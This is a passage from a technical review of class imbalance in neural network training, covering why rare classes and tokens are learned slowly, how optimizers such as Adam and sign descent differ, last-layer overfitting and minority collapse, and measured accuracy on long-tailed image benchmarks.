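| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 million | 450% | 275% | 166% | 0% |
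| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 292% | 164% | 113% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 145% | 90% | 64% | 0% |

The delay grows with rarity, but much more slowly than in the toy problem. When the rare class had 1,500 images, ResNet-18 took 2.1 times as long to learn it as to learn the whole dataset. With 50 images, it took 3.9 times as long, although the class was 30 times rarer. The delay probably grows slowly because the classes share features, so images of trucks and cats also train many of the weights that the network needs to recognize the rare class. The delay was shorter in the largest network than in the smallest.

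Because of these delays, early stopping can end training before the network has learned the rare classes. Many practitioners stop when accuracy on held-out data levels off, to save time and avoid overfitting. If a class makes up 1% of the held-out data, raising its accuracy from zero to 80% adds only 0.8 percentage points to overall accuracy, and a small decline on the common classes can hide the improvement. Tracking accuracy separately for each class avoids this problem, but it does not help with unlabelled subgroups.

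### Slower learning in sparse regions

Gradient descent also fits sparse regions of the input space more slowly. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, studied networks learning a wave-like pattern of frequency κ, where a higher κ means that the target oscillates more rapidly. For inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions, they find that the time to learn the pattern near x is of order

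κ^d / p(x)

Halving the density therefore doubles the training time for any number of dimensions d, whereas the nearest-neighbour distances calculated earlier depend very little on density when d is large.

The analysis replaces the network with its neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of an extremely wide network whose weights barely change. In this approximation, the error is a sum of fixed patterns, called eigenfunctions, whose contributions each shrink at a constant rate. For inputs on a circle (d = 2), each eigenfunction is a wave that oscillates faster where the data are denser. Its local frequency is q√p(x)/Z, where p(x) is the data density, q is a whole number and Z is a constant. Its contribution to the error shrinks at a rate proportional to Z²/q², with a slightly different formula for even q.

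Representing a target of frequency κ in a region of density p requires an eigenfunction with q√p/Z ≈ κ, or q ≈ κZ/√p. Gradient descent learns this eigenfunction at a rate proportional to p/κ², so the learning time is proportional to κ²/p. Basri and colleagues prove an upper bound of this form, up to logarithmic factors, for a two-layer network in which only the first layer is trained, on data whose density is constant within each of several regions. The lowest density determines the time to fit the whole circle. In an experiment with three regions with densities in the ratio 1:2:4, the network learned the two denser regions 1.96 and 3.89 times as fast as the sparsest one.

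For higher dimensions the formula is a conjecture based on experiments. On an ordinary sphere, where d = 3, Basri and colleagues made the data in one hemisphere two, three or four times as dense as in the other. The network learned the denser hemisphere 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99 times as fast, so density had a weaker effect than the formula predicts. They attribute the shortfall to the experiments' sensitivity to sampling.

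The kernel approximation limits how well this analysis applies to practical networks. Basri and colleagues also prove that deep networks of finite width follow their kernel, but the proof requires a width that grows with at least the 24th power of the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, that factor alone is 10⁷². Networks of practical size also learn new features during training, which the approximation excludes. The analysis uses squared error on a numerical target, so it does not directly predict when a classifier's cross-entropy or accuracy improves.

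Uneven density also makes it harder to choose when to stop training. Suppose the true signal varies slowly and the labels contain rapidly varying noise. With uniform data, training can stop after the network has learned the signal but before it fits the noise, but with uneven data there may be no such point. In one example from Basri and colleagues, the network took 40 passes to fit the slow component in the sparse region, and by then it had fitted most of the fast component in the dense region. Stopping early would have underfitted the sparse region, while training longer would have overfitted noise in the dense region.

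### Rare words, Adam and sign descent

Language models predict which token (a word or part of a word) comes next, so they are classifiers with tens of thousands of classes. Token frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, which says that the frequency of the k-th most common token is proportional to 1/k. The less common tokens together make up a large part of the text, so learning them slowly also keeps the average loss high, whereas in a two-class problem with a 1% minority, slow learning on the minority directly affects only 1% of the data.

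Kunstner and colleagues trained the small version of the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the least frequent tokens, while the Adam optimizer made progress on all ten groups. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so it can still make large updates to weights with small gradients.

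Sign descent uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. In the toy problem, it moves w_k by s at every step, regardless of the class's prior. In the cross-entropy version, the margin grows at a constant speed, so the loss falls exponentially at the same rate for every class. As Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge, these simplified models favour sign descent because each class has its own weights.

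They also produced the effect in images. They started with the MNIST dataset, which has ten classes of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, made by copying existing images and adding a small barcode. These rare classes made up half of the data. Full-batch gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves. Sampling noise cannot explain the difference, because every step used all the data. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved SGD's performance.

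Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, calculate how the delay grows with vocabulary size. Their model predicts the next word from the current word alone and is trained on squared error. Each current word has its own weights, so the speed of learning depends on how frequent the current word is. Under Zipf's law, the word of rank k takes about k steps to learn, so after t steps the model has learned the words up to about rank t. In a vocabulary of d words, these account for a share log t / log d of the reducible error. Cutting that error to a fraction ε of its initial value therefore takes about d^(1−ε) steps.

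Sign descent takes a number of steps proportional to √d instead. By the full formulas, cutting the error tenfold with a vocabulary of 32,000 words takes about 5,700 steps with gradient descent and 210 with sign descent. Sign descent's advantage depends on how heavy the tail is. If word frequencies fell as 1/k², the number of steps for gradient descent would not depend on the vocabulary size, while sign descent would still take more steps for larger vocabularies.

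*Provable Benefit of SignGD* (Yadav, Xie et al., 2025) proves a similar result for cross-entropy and rare outputs. The model has one logit per token and no input, so it learns only the token frequencies. The gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus the true frequency, and for a rare token both soon become tiny. With a fixed step size and a small enough target error, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size. The bound for sign descent grows only with powers of the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Adam also outperforms gradient descent in this model, but the paper shows that existing theory does not explain why.

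Frequency still affects how fast Adam learns when it uses small batches. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) estimates how long a model takes to start learning what follows a context that occurs in a fraction 1/V of the examples. The average gradient for that context is proportional to 1/V, while its random variation is proportional to 1/√V. SGD's speed depends on the average gradient, so its waiting time grows in proportion to V. Adam's speed depends on the ratio of the average to the variation, so its waiting time grows in proportion to √V. By this estimate, a context that is 10,000 times rarer takes SGD 10,000 times as long to start learning and Adam 100 times as long.

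Class imbalance alone does not determine whether Adam beats SGD. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found that SGD could handle rare tokens with small batches, and that the difference between frequency groups was larger with big batches. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) found that Adam had the advantage on human DNA, even though the five tokens in the vocabulary were almost equally common. SGD could outperform Adam on a heavy-tailed image dataset with 19,167 classes. The same paper found that, for a fixed amount of training data, the advantage generally shifted from SGD to Adam as batches grew. Smaller batches allow more steps on the same data, which may be why rare tokens are less of a problem for SGD when batches are small.

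The results on images are also mixed. In preliminary tests, Bachoc and colleagues found that the minority's relative delay was similar under AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and ordinary gradient descent, even when the absolute training time changed. The benefit of Adam may depend on the kind of imbalance, since their tests had one rare group and the barcode experiment had thousands of rare classes.

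Adam can also leave rare tokens with too little probability after training has settled. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, attributes this to the running estimate of gradient size, which Adam divides each update by. On most steps a rare token is not the correct answer, and a small gradient lowers its logit. When the token is correct, a large gradient raises its logit but also increases the running estimate, which makes the upward update smaller. The estimate then decays until the token appears again, so the downward updates become larger.

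Kar solves a simplified case in which the token appears at regular intervals and the optimizer is RMSProp, which resembles Adam but does not average successive gradients. Let g be the number of steps between appearances divided by the length of the optimizer's memory in steps. When both are long, the token's probability settles at a fraction

g / (2(e^(g/2) − 1))

of its true frequency. With a memory of 20 steps, a token that appears every 100 steps has g = 5 and receives about 22% of the correct probability. That adds 1.5 to its cross-entropy. Reducing the step size does not remove the bias, but a longer memory or larger batches reduce it. SGD has no such bias in this model.

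A small language model trained on artificial data using Adam with a 20-step memory gave tokens expected less than once in 20 batches about a fifteenth of their correct probability, as a geometric mean. With a 1,000-step memory, the bias almost disappeared. SGD had the lowest test loss, 3.47, compared with 3.60 for Adam with the short memory and 3.54 with the long one. Kar notes that the problem affects only extremely rare tokens when batches contain millions of tokens, as in the initial training of large language models.

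### Equal training loss, unequal test loss

Longer training can remove the part of the gap that comes from unfinished learning, if the network can fit the rare examples. Adam can often remove it in fewer steps. Neither adds cases missing from the training set or separates classes that overlap. Giving rare examples more weight can also speed up their learning, but the effect of the weights fades once the network fits every example.

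A rare class can have a higher test loss than a common one even if both reach the same training loss, because the rare class's training loss is an average over only a few examples. Suppose inputs have 100 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class. The average of 1,000 examples typically lies about 0.32 from the true centre of the class, while the average of ten lies about 3.2 away. A flexible network can fit all the training examples of both classes, but those of the rare class are a much less accurate guide to where new examples will fall. Mustapha and colleagues found a gap between training and test performance on minority classes, which fits this explanation.

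Kunstner and colleagues focus on training loss and warn that fitting rare classes well may lead to overfitting, but in their GPT-2 experiment the loss on held-out text showed a similar pattern across frequency groups. Many large language models train on most of their text only once, so the loss on each new batch, measured before the model is updated on it, is close to a test loss. Slow learning of rare tokens therefore raises the loss on new text. Image classifiers often train for hundreds of passes over a small dataset, which is long enough to fit the rare classes but also to overfit them.

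## How the last layer overfits rare classes

Part of the gap between training and test performance on rare classes can arise in the last layer, which is a linear classifier. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers, its feature vector h, and the last layer computes the logit of class c as

o_c = w_c · h + b_c

Here w_c is a list of weights called the class vector, and b_c is a constant. Feature vectors often have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so the last layer can tell the training examples apart in many ways, including by accidental patterns that new examples will not share.

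### Training margins and test margins

*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) studies this problem in a model simple enough to solve. Each input x has d coordinates and belongs to the minority class with probability π. Minority inputs are normally distributed around a point μ and majority inputs around −μ, both with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The classifier computes a score β · x + β₀, where β has length 1, and predicts the minority class if the score is positive. The margin is therefore the score for a minority example and minus the score for a majority example.

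The max-margin classifier uses the β and β₀ that make κ, the smallest margin in the training set, as large as possible. It matters for neural networks because gradient descent can lead to it. If a flat boundary can separate the two classes, the weights of a linear classifier trained on cross-entropy by gradient descent keep growing, and their direction converges to the max-margin solution. Lyu and colleagues prove that such a boundary almost certainly exists in large problems when n/d, the number of training examples per coordinate, is below a threshold.

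In that case the margin of a new example behaves like

ρ‖μ‖ ± β₀ + G

where G is a standard normal variable, the sign is plus for the minority and minus for the majority, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between β and μ. A perfectly learned direction would have ρ = 1. The margin of a typical training example behaves like

max(κ, ρ‖μ‖ ± β₀ + G)

The training margins follow the same bell curve, except that every value below κ has moved up to κ. No training example has a negative margin, so the training error is zero. The margins of new examples follow the full curve, and the fraction below zero is the test error. Because β₀ is negative when the classes are imbalanced, the minority class's curve lies closer to the boundary and more of it falls below κ.

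In their main simulation, Lyu and colleagues drew 10,000 training examples, 15% of them from the minority, with 4,000 coordinates each, and set ‖μ‖ to 1.75. More than half of the minority's curve fell below the cutoff. Solving their equations for these settings gives κ ≈ 0.94, β₀ ≈ −0.60 and ρ ≈ 0.72, which determine the values in the table.

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin of new examples | 0.67 | 1.86 |
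| Share of training examples moved up to κ | 61% | 18% |
| Training error | 0% | 0% |
| Test error | 25% | 3% |
| Test error of the best possible classifier | 10% | 1% |

The last row shows that the class priors alone would produce a gap of about 9 percentage points. The trained classifier has a gap of 22 points, so overfitting adds the other 13.

Overfitting affects the minority class more because its training margins are easier to raise. The classifier can fit chance features of individual training examples by tilting β towards directions unrelated to the true difference between the classes. The average squared increase in margin over the whole training set is at most (1 − ρ²)d/n, or 0.19 here. Raising every margin in a small class adds little to that average. In the simulated setting, the minority supplies 15% of the examples and accounts for 60% of the total squared increase. The equations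 also imply that a class's average margin increase is inversely proportional to its share of the data. Training raises the average minority margin by 0.55 and the average majority margin by 0.10, and neither increase carries over to new examples.

Lyu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real features:

| Data | Training examples | Features | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of immune cell | 953 | 2,000 gene measurements | 20% |
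| Photographs of dogs and deer | 555 | 512, from a pretrained image network | 10% |
| Positive and negative film reviews | 6,377 | 768, from the language model BERT | 2% |

In all three cases, cut-off normal curves fitted the training scores well, and the minority class had lower test accuracy. For the photographs and reviews, the last layer was fitted to examples that had not been used to train the feature extractor, so the overfitting must have come from the last layer. When n/d is above the threshold and the classes overlap even in the training data, the theory predicts a milder distortion of the training margins, which fades as n/d grows.

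### Larger margins for rare classes

One remedy is margin rebalancing, which requires a margin of τκ from minority examples and κ from majority examples, with τ greater than 1. Lyu and colleagues show that this leaves β unchanged and only shifts the constant:

β₀(τ) = β₀(1) + κ(1) × (τ − 1)/(τ + 1)

In the simulated setting, τ ≈ 4.4 brings β₀ to zero and both test errors to 10%. A classifier using the true μ could achieve 4% on both. The six-point gap remains because β lies 44 degrees from μ, and no choice of τ changes β's direction. Margin rebalancing therefore has the same limitation as correcting the logits for the class priors.

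Cao, Wei and colleagues proposed the label-distribution-aware margin loss, or LDAM, in 2019. It subtracts a margin proportional to n_c^(−1/4) from the correct class's logit during training, where n_c is the number of training examples in class c. A class with 50 examples gets a margin 3.2 times as large as one with 5,000. The exponent comes from a bound on each class's error that is roughly proportional to 1/(γ_c √n_c), where γ_c is the class's margin. If two classes must share a fixed total margin, the sum of their bounds is smallest when γ_c is proportional to n_c^(−1/4).

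Lyu and colleagues argue that such bounds can be too conservative because they ignore how the data are distributed. In their model, the best τ grows roughly as 1/√π when the minority is small. In the simulated setting, LDAM's rule gives τ ≈ 1.5, which would produce error rates of 19% on the minority and 5% on the majority. LDAM does improve accuracy on benchmarks. Hwang, Hur and Kim (2026), in *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal*, list published accuracies of 42.0% with LDAM against 38.5% with ordinary cross-entropy on CIFAR-100-LT, and 51.3% against 44.4% on ImageNet-LT.

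How much rebalancing can achieve depends on how many coordinates there are per minority training example. Call this number q, and let S = ‖μ‖². Lyu and colleagues consider problems in which the dimension grows while the minority's share shrinks. Their result has three cases:

- If q is far below S, both errors tend to zero without any rebalancing.
- If q is between S and S², the minority error tends to 100% without rebalancing and to zero with a suitable τ.
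- If q is far above S², no τ gives a lower balanced error than guessing.

In the middle case the classifier has learned a useful direction, but its boundary is so badly placed that it misclassifies nearly every new minority example.

### Drift between training and test features

The discussion so far has treated the features as fixed, but in an ordinary network the earlier layers also train on the rare examples, so the features can overfit too. Ye and colleagues reported in 2020 that image networks give a class's new images different features from its training images, and that the difference is larger for rare classes than for common ones. The difference shifts new images of a rare class towards regions where that class has a low score. To compensate, Ye and colleagues shrink the logits of rare classes during training, so that the network has to produce larger logits for them, and remove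 the shrinkage at test time.

Some of this drift would appear even if the features did not overfit, because the average of a few training examples is a poor estimate of a class's true centre. The pretrained networks described earlier are better evidence that the features overfit, because retraining all their weights packed a rare class's training examples together while new examples of that class stayed spread out.

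### Longer class vectors for common classes

The last layer can also favour common classes by giving them longer class vectors. Apart from the constant b_c, a logit is the length of the class vector times the length of the feature vector times the cosine of the angle between them. A longer class vector therefore gives its class a higher logit at the same angle.

Suppose that two class vectors are at right angles and a feature vector lies between them. If the class vectors are equally long, the decision boundary is at 45 degrees from each. If the common class's vector is twice as long, the boundary is 63 degrees from it and only 27 degrees from the rare class's vector. The features of new rare-class examples then have to drift much less toward the common class's vector before the network misclassifies them.

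*Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which more frequent classes tended to have longer vectors, leaving less of the feature space to rare classes. This may be because the gradient from each training example pulls its class's vector towards the example's feature vector, and common classes have more examples. The strength of each pull equals the probability that the network still gives to other classes.

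Weight balancing (Alshammari et al., 2022) evens out these lengths with stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a cap on the length of each vector. In a comparison by Hwang and colleagues, it reaches 32.6% accuracy on the Few classes of CIFAR-100-LT, compared with 11.9% for ordinary cross-entropy. Its accuracy is also 8 points higher on the Many classes, which a shift of the boundary towards the common classes could not explain. However, stronger weight decay changes the whole network, and the published results come from different training set-ups, so the figures do not show how much of the improvement comes from evening out the lengths.

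### Neural collapse and Minority Collapse

The angles between class vectors matter as well as their lengths. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern called neural collapse, which appears when all classes are equally common and training continues long after the network has fitted every example. The feature vectors of each class converge to their mean. Measured from their common centre, the class means become equally long and as far apart in angle as possible, and each class vector lines up with its own class mean. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means is −1/(K − 1), so with ten classes they are about 96 degrees apart.

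*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) explains the pattern with the Layer-Peeled Model, which removes every layer below the last and lets training choose each example's feature vector directly. Training minimizes the average cross-entropy while limiting the average squared length of the class vectors and that of the feature vectors. These limits stand in for weight decay. Fang and colleagues prove that when every class has the same number of training examples, every solution of this problem shows neural collapse.

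The symmetry disappears when classes differ in size. Fang and colleagues solved the model numerically for several majority classes of one size and several minority classes of another. As the imbalance ratio rose, the angles between the minority class vectors shrank, and above a finite ratio the vectors became identical, an effect Fang and colleagues call Minority Collapse. This lowers the average loss because the model limits length. Separate directions for the rare classes use up length that could instead push the common classes farther apart, and they reduce the loss on only a few examples.

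They tested the prediction on VGG13, a standard image network, using seven CIFAR-10 classes with 5,000 images each and three classes with fewer. The average cosine between the three minority class vectors rose to 1 at a finite imbalance ratio, close to the predicted one. The vectors merged at a lower ratio when weight decay was ten times stronger. In ResNet-18, with the same class split, they merged at a much higher ratio of 5,000, when each minority class had a single image.

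A network in Minority Collapse gives all the minority classes the same probability for every input. With three such classes, the loss on a minority example is at least log 3, or about 1.10. At an imbalance ratio of 1,000, this adds less than 0.0005 to the average loss, so the collapse is hard to detect from the average. Fang and colleagues point out that the collapse also keeps the training error above zero. Minority Collapse is therefore a failure to fit the training examples of the rare classes, whereas the max-margin classifier fits those examples perfectly but fails on new ones.

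Fang and colleagues also measured test accuracy with five or six training images per minority class. Adding majority images until each majority class had 1,000 times as many images as each minority class lowered minority accuracy, although the minority images stayed the same. The added images also changed the class priors, which would lower minority accuracy even without collapse. Oversampling the minority widened the angles between its class vectors. On Fashion-MNIST with five majority classes, it raised a VGG11 network's minority accuracy from 20% to 57%. The best accuracy never came from oversampling 1,000-fold, which would have balanced the classes completely.

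### What sets the threshold

The theorem that Fang and colleagues prove covers only the limit of an infinite imbalance ratio. Their evidence for a finite threshold is numerical. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the exact threshold for a closely related model, which adds penalties on the squared lengths to the loss instead of limiting them. Let λ be the geometric mean of the penalty strengths on class vectors and features, N the total number of training examples and n_B the number in each minority class. The minority predictions merge once

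Nλ ≥ √n_B

With k_A majority and k_B minority classes, this is the same as an imbalance ratio of at least

(1/k_A) × [1/(λ√n_B) − k_B]

When λ = 0.005 and each minority class has 100 examples, the threshold ratio is only 3 with five majority and five minority classes. It is 4.3 with three majority and seven minority classes.

Hong and Ling trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with these settings, and its predictions for the minority classes merged where the formula predicted. To match the theory, they switched off ordinary weight decay and penalized the features and the last layer directly. Their formula for a second threshold, above which all ten classes merge, was less accurate, as the networks reached that state earlier than predicted.

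The first form of the condition shows that the imbalance ratio matters only indirectly. If Nλ is held at 10, minority classes with up to 100 examples collapse and larger ones do not, however many examples the majority classes have. At a fixed λ, adding majority examples causes collapse because the loss is an average over examples while the penalty on features is a sum, so the penalty's relative weight grows with the dataset. Hong and Ling prove that if Nλ and the imbalance ratio both stay fixed as the dataset grows, the geometry gradually approaches the symmetric one seen with balanced data. The remaining asymmetry shrinks at least as fast as 1/log N, so halving this bound requires squaring the size of the dataset.

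Other versions of the model also have thresholds. Dang and colleagues restricted the last hidden layer's outputs to non-negative numbers, as many networks do. The class means are then at right angles to one another, with lengths that depend on class size, and each class has its own threshold for becoming indistinguishable from others. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for Minority Collapse in contrastive learning, which trains features by comparing pairs of examples. The condition applies to datasets with one majority class and several equally small minority classes.

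### Whether rare classes should collapse at all

Several methods for long-tailed data try to restore full neural collapse, for example by fixing the class vectors in the symmetric arrangement before training. This keeps the rare classes apart, but it also tends to make the network map all of a rare class's training examples to one point. Collapse on the training data does not imply collapse on new data, and Hong and Ling cite evidence that the features of test images do not collapse on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10.

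Hwang and colleagues argue that rare classes should collapse only partly. In their model, a class whose training features have spread s around their mean has a test error of

Φ(−(γ − as) / √(σ² + φ(s)/n_c))

Here γ is the distance from the class mean to the boundary, a is the distance lost per unit of spread, and σ² is noise that more data cannot remove. The term φ(s)/n_c is the extra variance that comes from having only n_c examples. Hwang and colleagues assume that φ falls as the spread increases from zero. Increasing the spread from zero then moves the class mean closer to the boundary but also reduces the extra variance, and this reduction is larger for small classes. They prove that, below a certain number of examples, some spread gives a lower error than none.

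For example, with γ = 2, a = σ = 1 and φ(s) = 20e^(−2s), a spread of 0.4 lowers the error from 18.6% to 16.9% for a class with five examples, but raises it from 2.5% to 5.6% for a class with 500. The conclusion depends on the assumption about φ, which Hwang and colleagues base on earlier work on learning from few examples. They describe a proof for trained networks as an open problem.

Their method combines the fixed symmetric class vectors with LDAM's fourth-root margins and a layer that switches on different features for different inputs. On CIFAR-100-LT, it reached 54.7% accuracy overall and 31.7% on the Few classes. Removing the margin loss lowered accuracy on the Few classes to 26.7%, and giving every class the same margin lowered overall accuracy by 1.9 points. The method had the best overall accuracy in their comparison, although weight balancing scored one point higher on the Few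 classes.

The evidence that spread itself causes the gain is weaker. The features of Few classes were 1.76 times as spread out as those of Many classes with the method, compared with 1.33 times with ordinary cross-entropy. But these ratios were measured on test images, and overfitting could also spread out the features of a rare class's test images. Hwang and colleagues also report that compressing the features of rare classes further made the network generalize worse on those classes, which supports their argument more directly.

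### Why loss weights can stop mattering

Byrd and Lipton reported in 2019 that giving rare classes more weight in the loss moves a deep network's decision boundary early in training, but that the effect fades as training continues.

The shape of cross-entropy explains the fading. When the margin m is large, the loss is close to e^(−m), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

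A tenfold weight is therefore equivalent to increasing the required margin by 2.3 units. If the network can separate the training classes, all the margins keep growing, so this fixed amount matters less and less. In the earlier two-class calculation with priors of 0.99 and 0.01, the unweighted margins at time 10,000 are 9.9 for the common class and 5.3 for the rare one. At time 100 million they are 19.1 and 14.5. The difference stays at 4.6, so the rare class's margin rises from 53% to 76% of the common one's. The position of a linear boundary depends on the ratio of the margins, so weighted and unweighted training eventually lead to the same boundary.

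The effect of subtracting a constant from a logit fades for the same reason. Lyu and colleagues cite a proof that LDAM's training procedure does not converge to the margin ratio it is meant to reach. In practice, training stops after a finite time, so these methods can still help.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the early benefit of re-weighting by training a small convolutional network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. With the ordinary loss, the network distinguished the two common digits from each other by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. When the loss was weighted inversely to class size, the network had made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70.

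They explain this order with a model that again treats the features as free variables, but uses squared error instead of cross-entropy. In this model the network separately learns to tell common classes from each other, common classes from rare ones, and rare classes from each other. If the imbalance ratio is R, telling rare classes apart takes √R times as long as telling common ones apart, or ten times as long at a ratio of 100. Weighting classes in inverse proportion to the square root of their size makes all three distinctions take nearly the same time to learn. Weighted and unweighted training still end at the same solution, because the network can match every target exactly.

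Loss weights can keep their effect if something stops the margins from growing. Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay restored part of this effect. In *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) study a model in which all feature and class vectors have length 1. They prove that if the loss is averaged first within each class and then across classes, its minimum has the full symmetric geometry of neural collapse at any imbalance ratio, as long as every class has at least one example. This averaging weights each example by 1/n_c and rules out Minority Collapse at the minimum. But the theorem describes only the training features, so a rare class with one example would satisfy it no matter where the features of new examples fall.

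## Measured error on rare classes

Most measurements of the gap between common and rare classes come from a few long-tailed image benchmarks. Researchers train on data with hundreds or thousands of images of some classes and only a handful of others, then test on equal numbers from every class. They usually report accuracy, so they measure the gap in 0-1 error, and the gap in cross-entropy may differ.

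### Building a long-tailed benchmark

CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT come from balanced datasets. As *Why Not Hyperparameter-Friendly Optimisation?* (2026) describes, researchers remove training images so that class sizes fall exponentially, and leave the evaluation images balanced. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in each of its 100 classes. For an imbalance ratio of 100, the class in position i, counting from 0, keeps

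500 × 100^(−i/99)

images. The first class keeps all 500, the middle classes keep about 50 and the last class keeps 5. ImageNet-LT and Places-LT are also cut-down versions of larger datasets. iNaturalist 2018 is different, because its imbalance is natural. It contains photographs of wild species, and the class sizes reflect how often people photographed each one. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *CUE*, give the sizes of the last three training sets in this table.

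| Benchmark | Classes | Training images | Training images per class | Test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT, ratio 100 | 100 | about 11,000 | 5 to 500 | 100 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,800 | 5 to 1,280 | 50 |
| Places-LT | 365 | 62,500 | 5 to 4,980 | 100 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,500 | 2 to 1,000 | 3 |

The artificial benchmarks give better evidence than iNaturalist about whether rarity itself raises error. On iNaturalist, a species may have few photographs because it is small, shy or hard to tell from its relatives, and the same trait may make it hard for a network to recognize. In the artificial benchmarks, researchers choose which classes become rare, so those classes need not be inherently harder. They can also train one network on the full dataset and another on the reduced one, then compare the two on the same test images of a class.

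Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) varied the class imbalance of CIFAR-100-LT in *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition*. With ordinary cross-entropy, overall accuracy fell from 44.5% at an imbalance ratio of 50 to 41.4% at 100 and 37.2% at 200. The classes and test images stayed the same, so differences in their difficulty cannot explain the drop. But raising the ratio from 50 to 200 also removes about a quarter of the training images, so uneven class sizes may not be the whole cause.

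Comparing common and rare classes within a single training run is weaker evidence, even on an artificial benchmark, because the classes may also differ in difficulty. CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100 has only 30 classes with fewer than 20 images, and these could by chance be harder or easier than the rest.

### From the first controlled study to current methods

In an early controlled study, *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017) compared four remedies for class imbalance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: oversampling, undersampling, two-phase training, and shifting the decision threshold to compensate for class priors. Terven and colleagues cite the study as evidence that imbalance can greatly reduce recognition and that the choice of sampling method matters.

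Buda and colleagues mainly used AUC, adapted to more than two classes, because overall accuracy is hard to interpret on imbalanced data. AUC leaves out errors caused by a badly placed threshold. Most studies now report accuracy on a balanced test set, which includes those errors. They also report accuracy separately for the Many, Medium and Few groups of classes, where a Few class usually has fewer than 20 training images.

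Accuracy has risen since then. *SciLT* (Chen and Su, 2026) lists ImageNet-LT results for methods that use no outside data, from 47.3% for a 2019 method to 60.9% for a 2023 method. A 2024 method that starts from a model pretrained on web images reached 77.0%.

Zhu and colleagues show how much of the gap remains without pretraining by training a small vision transformer, a common type of image network, from random weights. The table compares ordinary cross-entropy, Balanced Softmax and their own method, CAR. They combined CAR with ConCutMix, which creates extra training images by pasting part of one image into another.

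| Dataset | Method | Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | Cross-entropy | 69.7% | 43.9% | 16.3% |
| ImageNet-LT | Balanced Softmax | 69.8% | 53.1% | 30.2% |
| ImageNet-LT | CAR + ConCutMix | 69.6% | 55.9% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Cross-entropy | 68.2% | 45.4% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Balanced Softmax | 68.8% | 58.6% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | CAR + ConCutMix | 68.9% | 60.1% | 37.4% |

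On both datasets, networks trained with cross-entropy were about 53 percentage points more accurate on the Many classes than on the Few classes. CAR with ConCutMix reduced the gap to 31 points, almost entirely by raising accuracy on the Few classes. On iNaturalist, the gap with cross-entropy was only 10 points.

Zhu and colleagues' figures need some caution because their overall accuracies do not always agree with their group accuracies. On iNaturalist, they report 70.55% overall for Balanced Softmax but no more than 70.48% for any group, although an average cannot exceed the highest group's accuracy. However, separate experiments give similar results for the groups. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, combined five existing methods with a technique of their own and trained ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet-LT. Accuracy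 was 64% to 70% on the Many classes and 34% to 40% on the Few classes.

Papers also differ in how they form the groups. Terven and colleagues' overall accuracies match the plain average of their three groups, which suggests that each group contains a third of the classes. The usual thresholds put only 136 of ImageNet-LT's 1,000 classes in the Few group, so Terven and colleagues' Few group probably includes many classes with more than 20 images. This would make its accuracy higher than under the usual definition.

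### The worst class

A group average can hide classes that a network almost never recognizes. Zhu and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on the worst class. For eight existing methods, this accuracy was between 0% and 10% on ImageNet-LT and between 0% and 8% on CIFAR-100-LT. With Balanced Softmax, for example, accuracy on ImageNet-LT averaged 30% across the Few classes but was 6% on the worst class.

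On the training images, the lowest accuracy for any class was at least 80% with every method, and almost 92% with Balanced Softmax on ImageNet-LT. The networks had fitted most of the worst class's training images but could not recognize new ones. Overfitting produces this pattern, and slow learning does not explain it.

CAR raised worst-class accuracy to 18% on ImageNet-LT and 14% on CIFAR-100-LT, and adding ConCutMix raised it to 22% and 18%. CAR uses the confusion matrix, a table of the share of each class's examples that the network assigns to each class. With one column per true class and the correct predictions left out, the entries in each column add up to that class's error. CAR gives more weight to the columns of rare classes, then penalizes the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

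Zhu and colleagues justify the penalty with an upper bound on the error of each class. The bound has two terms, one proportional to the spectral norm and another containing the factor

√(K / (m_min − 8K))

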